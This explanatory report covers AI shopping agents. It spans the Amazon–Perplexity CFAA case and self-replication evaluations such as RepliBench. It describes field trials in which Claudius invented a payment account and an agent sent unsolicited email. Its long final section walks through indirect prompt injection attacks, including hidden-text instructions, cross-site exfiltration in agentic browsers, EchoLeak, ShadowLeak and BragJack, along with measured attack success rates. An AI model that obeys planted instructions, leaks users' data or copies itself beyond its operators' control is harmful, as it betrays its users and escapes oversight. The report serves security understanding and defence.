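Before the Comet browser came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not permit the company's AI products to use its store, and it repeated this after the launch. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from October, Amazon accused Perplexity of entering the store covertly. It also complained about earlier purchases that Perplexity had made for users through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Comet's agent instead uses the customer's own account.

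The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity was mainly about how Perplexity's Comet agent identified itself. The agent did not announce itself in its user-agent line. If it had, Amazon could have used that to block it. Amazon says in its complaint, as quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, that its Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the line after Amazon first blocked the agent.

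Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1984, and a similar Californian law. For its federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer (in practice, almost any computer on the internet) without authorisation or by exceeding it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

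In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in the federal district court in San Francisco, indicated that the case was close but granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The many hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to block Comet easily met the $5,000 requirement. The law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, on this view, an agent may break the law even if the user has given it access to their account.

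The injunction had little effect because Chesney delayed it for a week and the appeals court then suspended it until judges there could hear the case.

### How Comet reaches Amazon's store

The appeal depended on the path a web page takes. When a customer opens a product page in Comet, the browser on her computer requests it from Amazon's server and displays it. If she has asked the assistant to find something, the assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click. The browser carries it out, and Amazon's server sends the next page to the customer's computer.

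According to Perplexity's appeal brief, as reported in PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, the assistant may send a snapshot of the page's code instead of a screenshot. The material is encrypted on its way to Perplexity, which deletes the screenshots within 30 days.

Amazon's server exchanges data with the customer's computer and never directly with Perplexity's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, explained this in a brief supporting Perplexity, and the court quoted its description as the clearest available.

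Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at a checkout without Apple being considered the visitor. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide where to go. According to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and sends and receives the traffic, even if it passes through a user's computer. Amazon also cited Perplexity's statement that the assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

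Both comparisons leave something out. Safari's autofill doesn't choose a product, while Comet's assistant may open a dozen pages that its user never asked for by name. But the assistant opens those pages on her computer and in her account, to do a task she gave it.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, cancelled the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

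Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, began with the wording of the Act, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person or an organisation. However advanced the assistant might be, he wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The assistant could not break the Act itself, so the court had to decide who had used it to enter Amazon's computers.

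The Supreme Court had already treated access as entering a computer system or a part of one. Smith applied that definition and concluded that the user enters Amazon's system, with the assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send instructions, but those activities alone are not entry. He reached the same result under the Californian law, which may define access more broadly but also depends on which person gained access or caused it.

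The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and courts read real ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the accused. Smith added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also told the court that Amazon's reading would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools to collect information in the public interest, according to the institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

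Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but Smith considered this a rather abstract injury because customers had chosen to use the assistant. Only one of the security risks described by Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's.

Chesney had asked whether the user's permission or Amazon's counted. Smith concluded that it was the user who had entered, so he did not need to decide whether Amazon could overrule her permission.

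### The earlier case of Power Ventures

Ten years earlier the same court had decided a case that seemed to favour Amazon. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it offered users rewards for inviting others and had messages sent to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the CFAA, although its users had agreed to share the promotion.

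Like Facebook, Amazon had told a company to stop, and the company had continued with its users' consent. Smith distinguished the cases by noting that the 2016 judges had analysed authorisation and had assumed, without discussing it, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. He said there were several differences between the cases but identified only this one, and he conceded that the description in the 2016 case implied that Power did access them.

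The facts of the 2016 case suggest a firmer distinction, based on whose machines connect to the site. Facebook had blocked Power's internet address, and Power had switched to others, which makes sense only if Power's own machines were connecting. Smith doesn't rely on this. If later courts do, the protection that Perplexity won would cover an agent running in the user's browser but might not cover one running in a company's data centre, even with the same model and instructions.

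Perplexity had relied on a different case, about a browser extension called UpVoice that copied data Facebook had already sent to its users. The trial court in that case found no unlawful access. Smith thought this case was also an imperfect match, because Comet's assistant appears to do more than collect data passively.

### What the ruling leaves open

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. Smith wrote that the ruling created no new legal regime for AI agents and did not settle whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for negligence. He also left open whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself enters the website.

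According to a footnote in the ruling, Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service that its users accept. This may be the part that matters most to customers, because if the user is the one accessing Amazon's site, she may also be the one breaking its rules, and Amazon can suspend her account. The ruling protects Perplexity from one kind of claim, but it doesn't give anyone a right to send an agent to a site whose owner doesn't want it there.

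The court called Comet's assistant a tool only in interpreting one word in one statute, and made no finding about how independently the software behaves. An agent that chose its own goals and paid its own bills would also not be a person under the Act. A court would have to find a person or company behind it, which would be harder than in Perplexity's case because there would be no user.

### Amazon's reply and the blocking of Muse

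Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August decision, calling Comet's assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

Ten days later Amazon began blocking a different agent. On 8 September Meta had launched Muse, a personal assistant that can shop, send email and fill in forms. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, first reported that Amazon was turning away customers who sent Muse to the store. They saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violates the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed".

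Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta said in its launch announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, that credentials go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Both accounts of the credentials could be true, because storage that hides a password from Muse still leaves it with Meta.

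On the six questions, Muse falls between Comet and a more independent system. The user starts the task, and Muse uses her Amazon account and pays with a single-use card from Link, a service run by the payments company Stripe. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Muse runs in a secure virtual machine, asks for confirmation before sensitive steps, and has a second agent, Sentinel, that must approve anything it sends online. If that virtual machine is on Meta's servers, as is usual for agents of this kind, Meta's own computers request the pages from Amazon, so Meta could not simply use Perplexity's argument.

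Amazon says shopping agents should follow the practice of food delivery apps and travel agencies. In The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), its spokesperson describes this practice as requiring businesses to opt in. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature, which buys from other companies' websites, identifies itself but lets brands opt out, which is a weaker requirement. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents away, because they could send customers to rival shops and reduce its advertising revenue.

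### The amended complaint and the iPhone ruling

Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. She notes that Amazon was now relying on contract law rather than hacking law, both in the complaint and in blocking Muse.

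Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported that the judge had dismissed part of the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

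A connection from Perplexity's servers would explain that result. The August decision relied on the fact that the browser runs on the customer's machine and requests Amazon's pages itself. If the iPhone assistant opened those pages through a browser on Perplexity's computers, Perplexity would be requesting the data from Amazon and would lose the main fact in its favour. Amazon's accusation about the servers is consistent with this explanation.

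This is an inference about the reason for the ruling. The claim about employees suggests another possibility, that people at Perplexity did something to the product that made the company responsible for its visits. Either way, Amazon has not yet proved anything. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law.

### Tests of self-replication

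Perplexity's assistant depends on its user for almost everything. Evaluators have tried to measure whether a model could operate without a user. The most demanding case is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to another computer and keeps running there without help. A system that could do this reliably would be hard to stop, because closing one account or switching off one server would leave the other copies running.

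RepliBench, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, breaks self-replication into four abilities: obtaining money and other resources, getting a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), installing the copy on a new computer, and keeping it running. AISI divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks and ran them in controlled settings.

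The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and above 50% on the hardest versions of nine. For example, it could rent computing power from cloud companies. The models had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

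Those scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model can reach 50% on that measure while failing most of the time:

```
7% success per attempt: 1 - 0.93^10 = about 52%
```

Whether ten attempts is a fair allowance depends on the task. A system can retry a failed software installation without penalty, but a bank that has rejected one false application will probably check the next more carefully.

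In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said that success on its self-replication evaluations had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. These two findings are compatible, because the percentage describes separate parts of the job. Suppose that self-replication takes four stages in a row and a model has a 60% chance at each:

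```
60% per stage: 0.6^4 = about 13%
90% per stage: 0.9^4 = about 66%
```

As with long web tasks, recovery from errors would change these figures, but they show how quickly the overall chance of success could change. If each stage became 50% more likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become about five times as likely to succeed.

AISI also made its judgement a year ago, about models available in 2025. Models have since become much better at long computer tasks, so "unlikely" may not apply to the systems of late 2026. The evaluations also don't show whether a model would try to copy itself without being told to.

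Some models are also harder to copy than others. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on protected servers, so copying one would first require getting past that protection. Open-weight models don't have this barrier because anyone can download them.

### Agents with inboxes, shops and social accounts

Field trials give agents some of what an independent actor would need and record what happens. They are more realistic than controlled tests, but nobody repeats them often enough to calculate a success rate, and people usually help the agents more than the headlines suggest.

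In the AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, several models each have a computer and an email account, share a group chat and work towards a common goal. The first four agents were told to choose a charity and raise money for it, and they raised about $2,000 in roughly a month. They planned the campaign and wrote the appeals themselves, which is more than most assistants do for their users, but Sage set the goal, provided the computers and could end the experiment at any time.

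In December 2025, Sage asked the agents it controlled to carry out acts of kindness. A Claude model emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his work, and he objected angrily in public. No user had asked for the message, so the complaint went to Sage, which told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. The episode is a minor example of how the last of the six questions works in practice. The agent's message named the project, so Pike could find a person to complain to.

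In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Its funds fell from $1,000 to less than $800. It sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

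Claudius was also less independent than a human shopkeeper. Staff from Andon Labs, the evaluation company that ran the trial with Anthropic, stocked the shelves, and the model's email tool could not reach the outside world. In a second phase, reported in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, so the poor results of the first phase are weak evidence about current models. The payment account that Claudius invented remains a concern, because an agent in charge of money can misdirect it even when nobody has attacked the system.

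The largest trial, which was not planned as research, began in January 2026, when the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most were OpenClaw agents running on their owners' computers. The site's claimed number of registered agents soon reached 1.5 million. Some wrote about founding religions or escaping human control, and many readers took this as a sign that machines were organising themselves.

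The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind those 1.5 million accounts, an average of about 88 each, and that the site could not check whether a poster was an AI system or a person using a script. Each agent's owner had to tell it to join, paid for its model and could switch it off. These agents had delegated access by most of the six questions, however independent their posts sounded. Moltbook is better evidence of how many accounts a few people can run than of what agents would do alone.

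### What agents lack and what people lack

An agent without a user has no person's name or documents to give a bank that checks identity. It also can't own property or sign a lease in its own right.

An agent can use accounts and credentials that a person obtains for it. Its owner can open a bank account, pass the identity check and hand over the password, and the bank may notice little difference when the agent uses the account. Identity checks are therefore good at slowing a system that acts without human help, but they do little to limit an agent with a willing human partner.

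A person who has learned to run an online shop can run perhaps two or three, but an operator who has set up one agent to do it can start a hundred copies for the price of the computing, and all of them can work through the night. Limiting each account on a website to a human pace will do little to detect any one of them.

Copies also share weaknesses. A hundred agents built on one model are likely to misread the same form in the same way. Their usage is also billed to one customer's account, so the model company can stop them all by closing it.

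Agents without users face their hardest barriers at the start, when they need a first account, a first payment and a first server. After that, their advantages in speed and number begin to help them. This is one reason to treat evaluations of whether agents can pass identity checks and raise money as more informative about independence than a high score for filling in web forms.

### Proposals for agent identity and liability

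Several researchers have proposed giving agents an identity that websites could check. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, along with information for people who deal with it, such as how to report a problem. A complaint could then reach the right operator even if thousands of agents used the same model.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth, the permission system that connectors use, so that an agent can prove who it is, which person it acts for and what that person has allowed. This proof goes further than a signed web request, and Amazon could use it to tell a customer's shopping assistant from a program that copies its catalogue, and to check that the customer had authorised purchases.

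Like signed requests, these schemes depend on operators choosing to take part. If websites penalised agents without an identity, they would also penalise people who automate their own browsing and would rather not identify themselves to every site.

Courts and legislators have so far looked for a person or company to hold liable for what a system does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after a chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In the United States, a 1999 model law on electronic transactions, adopted by nearly every state, lets "electronic agents" form contracts even when no individual has reviewed the terms. A user whose agent buys the wrong train ticket may therefore be bound by the purchase.

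The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American company law might let someone set up a limited liability company, put software in control of it and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. Other scholars dispute that the law permits this. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting sufficiently capable AI systems hold property, make contracts and bring legal claims. They argue that a system with something to lose would have more reason to cooperate with people.

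Critics of proposals to give AI agents legal personality worry that companies would use it to avoid paying for damage. If an agent were liable in its own name and had $50 in its account, a customer who lost $5,000 could recover at most $50 unless the law also required insurance or kept the operator responsible. Legal personality would also remove the main obstacle now facing agents without users, because a bank could open an account for an agent directly.

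## How content on a page can take control of an agent

An agent with delegated access to a user's accounts is supposed to work for that user, but it also reads text that strangers wrote, some of which may contain instructions for it. Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in a page, message or file as an instruction even though the user gave no such instruction.

People first used the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for commands that users typed themselves to override a chatbot's rules. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), by Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, described the version that matters for agents and named it indirect prompt injection. In this version, an attacker with no access to a chatbot plants instructions in material that the chatbot later retrieves. The paper demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

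### Why a model can't simply ignore a page's instructions

A model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. The harness adds markers to show where each part came from, and makers train their models to treat whatever a tool returns as information, not instructions. That training gives the model a strong tendency to follow the user rather than the page, but no separate software enforces it.

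Older software had a similar problem. Some websites pasted a visitor's words into a database command, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's words separately. A language model has no such separation, because it reads the page in the same way as it reads the user's request.

Users also often want an agent to follow instructions on a page. A rail operator's form may require the date with the day first, and an agent that ignored this would fail. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and it can judge wrongly. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem a company solves and moves on from.

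### From hidden text to a calendar entry

Suppose the user in Leeds again asks her assistant for the cheapest refundable ticket to London on Friday and a calendar entry for the trip. The assistant finds a travel blog with a table of fares. Below the table, in white text on a white background, the blogger has asked AI assistants to put the word "pineapple" in the title of any event they create.

The user would see only blank space there. The harness extracts the page's text and discards the colours, so the model receives the fares and the request about the pineapple in the same plain text, a few lines apart. A well-trained model would usually use the fares and ignore the request.

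This time the model doesn't, and it writes a call to the calendar tool with the right date, time and price, but with "pineapple" in the title. The call passes the harness's checks because no rule forbids the title. The calendar service accepts the user's token and creates the event, and the model correctly reports that the 10:15 is in her calendar.

Everything except the model worked as designed. The token showed the calendar service that the user had approved the application, but not who had chosen the title.

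Instructions planted in a page can do more harm when the agent has more access. An assistant that can only use a search index might repeat a false fare from a page. One that can fetch pages might also send information out by requesting a web address that contains something from the conversation. One connected to the user's email might forward a private message. Browser control also exposes every site where the user is signed in, and a shell exposes the files and stored passwords on the machine.

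An attacker can use a page that someone else owns. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes attacks that required only the ability to post on public websites. Their effects included switching on a user's camera and stealing files. More than 80% of the attacks succeeded against agents current in mid-2025.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes four zones that data can move between: the agent's conversation, the servers where its model runs, the websites the user visits and the wider internet. In an ordinary browser, decades-old rules keep one website's data away from another, but an agent can carry that data from one site to another.

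### The same-origin policy

The most important of those rules is the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. An origin is roughly one website (strictly, a combination of protocol, host name and port number). Code from one origin generally can't read or change a page from another. If a user has her bank open in one tab and a malicious site in another, that site's code can't read her balance. The policy also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as many sites do with advertisements.

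People can still move information between sites, for example by copying an account number from one tab and pasting it into another. A browser agent can do the same for them. The policy restricts the code on web pages, and the browser cannot always distinguish an agent's clicks and typing from the user's.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how seven browsers with built-in or added agents handled this. They made simple pages on which a fictional Alice named animals she liked, and placed some of the pages inside others. If an agent's summary of the outer page included an animal from the inner one, the agent had read both. The table shows some of the results, which date from late January and early February 2026.

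| Browser or agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types on a page when the user asks | Followed the test page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
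| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Four browsers met the conditions for a cross-site attack: Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Their agents could read a frame from another site and also type on the page. If an injection succeeded, a malicious page could therefore get content from another site and send it away.

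Claude for Chrome had the broadest powers and was the only agent that would run new code inside a page, including inside a frame from another site. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in agent mode also read text in password boxes that the screen showed only as dots. Firefox, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner had set to use a Claude model, gave that model only the text of the outer page, so the difference between Firefox and Claude for Chrome lay in what each product let a model see and do.

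### The attack on ChatGPT Atlas

For the proof of concept, the researchers built a page that contained a frame from another site, instructions for the agent and a form that submitted itself. When the user asked Atlas to summarise the page, it read the frame, included the frame's contents in the summary and typed the summary into the form, which sent it to the page's owner.

The attack also worked in reverse, with the framed page taking content from the page around it. This is more dangerous, because most sites with private information block other sites from framing their pages, but many show other companies' advertisements. The University of Washington's account compares it to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's messages.

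OpenAI declined the report because the researchers did not have a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out. The university later wrote that Perplexity had also declined. It did not give Perplexity's reason, so it isn't clear whether Perplexity shared OpenAI's objection.

OpenAI had a point, because when the researchers tested whether agents would follow a page's instructions, their own prompt told the agent to do what the page said, which few real users would type. Even with that prompt, the models behind Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini refused. The researchers did not try sophisticated injections, so the refusals don't show how the three would fare against a more determined attacker.

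However, the study was about what protection remains if an injection succeeds. In an ordinary browser, the same-origin policy still applies even if a malicious page deceives the user. In these four browsers, according to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, the policy protected users only as well as the agent resisted injection.

Other researchers have shown attacks that worked from start to finish. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes one on the Comet browser's agent, published in August 2025 by researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser. The user had asked the agent only to summarise a public page, but a comment on the page led the agent to read a one-time password in the user's mailbox and post it where the attacker could see it.

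A year later, on 5 August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge, according to Callahan, a writer for the news site Forkast. The user only had to visit a page with hidden instructions, and some makers declined to fix the problem. If this second-hand account is accurate, the demonstration answers OpenAI's objection for Atlas, though OpenAI shut that browser down four days later.

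In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agents frequently violated the same-origin policy, in ordinary use as well as under attack. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues point out that agents often have to work across the boundaries browsers keep between websites, which weakens the protection those boundaries provide.

An agent's memory can also carry information from one site to another. Near the end of the Washington tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, which it had gathered from several pages and earlier conversations. A false phone number for the user's bank, read on a phishing page, could enter an agent's memory in the same way. The agent might recognise the page as a fake when it visited, but repeat the number weeks later without recalling where it came from.

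### Harm within a single website

Keeping websites apart would not stop every injection. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a test on an imitation social network in which a direct message contains an instruction for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into her public profile. The message, the address and the profile all belong to one site, so the same-origin policy does not block the copying. To prevent this, the software would have to identify which parts of a site are private and which parts strangers can write.

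The main experiment in *The Agent Clicks Approve* also depends on the user's own session. In one example, a support engineer asks an agent only to read a page about whether a billing export is ready and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page, worded like part of an office procedure, directs the agent to an access request. The agent opens the request and approves it. This happened in all 70 attack runs.

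With no failures in 70 runs, the true success rate for that set-up is very likely above 95%. The result provides little evidence about other agents or more suspicious notes. But it suggests that an injection may work best when it looks like routine work, since nothing in the note would trigger a filter or look out of place to a person.

### EchoLeak, an attack through a connector

An injection can reach private data even if the agent doesn't operate a browser. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents, and in 2025 the company Aim Security found a way to make it leak them. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the flaw as the first zero-click prompt injection exploit in a real product, meaning the victim did not have to click anything.

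An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email and followed the instructions. Copilot put private information from elsewhere in the organisation's files into a web address, and requesting that address sent the information to the attacker.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the attack to a combination of features. Copilot could read messages from outsiders, search the company's private files and trigger a request to an address outside the company. Each feature is reasonable for an office assistant. Without the third, the attacker could have influenced Copilot's answer but not received the data.

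A flaw reported to Microsoft in February 2024 shows why that last step matters. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), the attack also began with an email and put data from the user's inbox into a web address, but Copilot displayed the address as a link that the user had to click. EchoLeak needed no click, which was the only point at which a cautious employee could have stopped the earlier attack.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and said it knew of no attack on a customer. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a widely used connector could leak data, but not that anyone lost data this way.

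ChatGPT's Deep Research had a related flaw, called ShadowLeak, when users connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions could make it search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker. The request came from OpenAI's computers, so the user's machine and her employer's network might have no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

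### BragJack, an attack through a browser extension

BragJack takes control of an agent by using a browser extension to send it commands directly, rather than by hiding instructions in a page. Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, used it on the assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, and on Claude in Chrome.

Ankura (2026) explains that these assistants have two parts: a web page from the maker, connected to the model, and a browser component that can open tabs, click and read. The component carries out commands from the page. Weizman's extension altered that page, or another address the component trusted, and sent commands from there. Training a model to distrust web pages does not help against this, because the commands appear to come from the user or the maker.

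The attack described in Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* needs a malicious extension in the user's browser, so an attacker could not use it on an arbitrary stranger. In the test on Comet, the agent opened the account's five latest emails, summarised them and sent the summary to another address. In Chrome, the extension could open local files and take screenshots.

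That condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* reports that the extension needed only permissions that ad blockers ordinarily have. Even without an agent, an extension with those permissions can read and change many web pages, including webmail. The agent mainly gave the extension access to things outside the page, such as files, the camera and the microphone.

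Google fixed its flaw, which had a severity score of 8.8, in January 2026. Microsoft fixed its own, which scored 4.2, in early July. All five makers had patched their products by the time Weizman published his findings in September, and he knew of no attacks on real users.

### Tricks designed for people

An attacker can also use older tricks meant to fool human visitors to a website, such as a fake virus warning or a button with a misleading label. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that security research on agents has concentrated on prompt injection and neglected these tricks.

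The study lists 20 attacks, some from the web and some specific to language models, and its researchers built 18 of them. Ten traditional web threats also worked on agents, often in a stronger form. The researchers tried 14 of the attacks on four major models from several companies and reproduced them on all four, so the weakness isn't limited to one company's models.

An agent manipulated in this way has been described as a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. An agent completing a booking routinely has to close pop-ups, accept notices and press buttons, so a malicious notice can look like one more step in the task. The notice doesn't have to address the agent or tell it to disregard its user.

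### How often attacks succeed

Published success rates range from under 1% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from how the tests were set up, especially how many attempts they allow and whether the maker's extra safeguards are running.

*Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* reported that when Claude for Chrome launched in August 2025, Anthropic had tricked the agent in 23.6% of its tests without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic has since published more detailed figures in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

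Public competitions are a more independent check, because outsiders look for the attacks. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan held one with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants sent 1.8 million attacks against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. Gray Swan then built a benchmark from the results.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a later competition that focused on instructions planted in material the agent reads. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model failed at least sometimes, and the attack success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5 and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

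| Test | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome at launch, August 2025 | One per case | Off | 23.6% |
| Claude for Chrome at launch, August 2025 | One per case | On | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, November 2025 | 1, 10 and 100 | Off | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a desktop, February 2026 | 1 and 200 | Off | 17.8% and 78.6% |
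| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a desktop, February 2026 | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Planted-instruction competition, 2026 | Each attempt counted separately | Varied | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |

Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the model. In a coding test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed even with 200 attempts and no extra safeguards, but on a desktop they eventually succeeded in most scenarios. A company that quoted only the coding result would give users of its browser agent the wrong impression.

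All of these models have successors, including Claude Opus 5, so the rates may overstate the danger from current products, or understate it because attackers also improve. The figures are more useful for showing how test conditions affect results.

### The effect of repeated attempts

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can usually try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that they all fail:

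```
1% per attempt, 100 attempts: 1 - 0.99^100 = about 63%
```

An attacker can make 100 attempts by sending 100 emails to one person whose assistant reads her inbox. He can also put a single injection on a page that many agents visit. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 1% chance of following it, he can expect about 100 successes.

Real attempts are not fully independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. At 4.7% per attempt, independent attacks would succeed about 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. A likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never work in 37% of them and have the same chance in all the rest:

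```
Chance per attempt where attacks can work: 4.7% / 0.63 = about 7.5%
Within 10 attempts:  0.63 x (1 - 0.925^10)  = about 34%
Within 100 attempts: 0.63 x (1 - 0.925^100) = about 63%
```

This fits all three measurements, but it is only a weak test of the explanation because two of the three were used to choose the numbers. If the explanation is roughly right, some users' tasks would be safe from these attacks, while in others a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed. The average does not show this difference.

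Testers also often know when an attack has failed and can adjust the next one. An attacker on the open web may get no such feedback, but he can subscribe to the same product and test his attacks on his own account before publishing them.

### Agents compared with people facing phishing

People also fall for planted messages. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to about 19,500 employees of a California hospital system over eight months. About 10% clicked a phishing link in the first month, and by the eighth month more than half had clicked at least one. The click rate varied widely with the message. About 2% of recipients clicked the link in a message about an email password, compared with about 31% for one about holiday policy.

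These rates are in the same range as many of those for agents, and they build up similarly over repeated attempts. However, the hospital study counted a click as a failure, even though a person who clicks may still notice that the page is fake before typing her password. Most agent tests count an attack as successful only when the agent carries out the harmful action.

Agents and people also make different kinds of mistake. David Kohlbrenner says in the University of Washington's account that agents are still open to attacks "that human users wouldn't fall for". A person asked to summarise a page doesn't read its invisible text, and she would be surprised if a commenter on the page asked for a code from her mailbox. An agent may have access to the page, the mailbox and the reply box at once and act within seconds.

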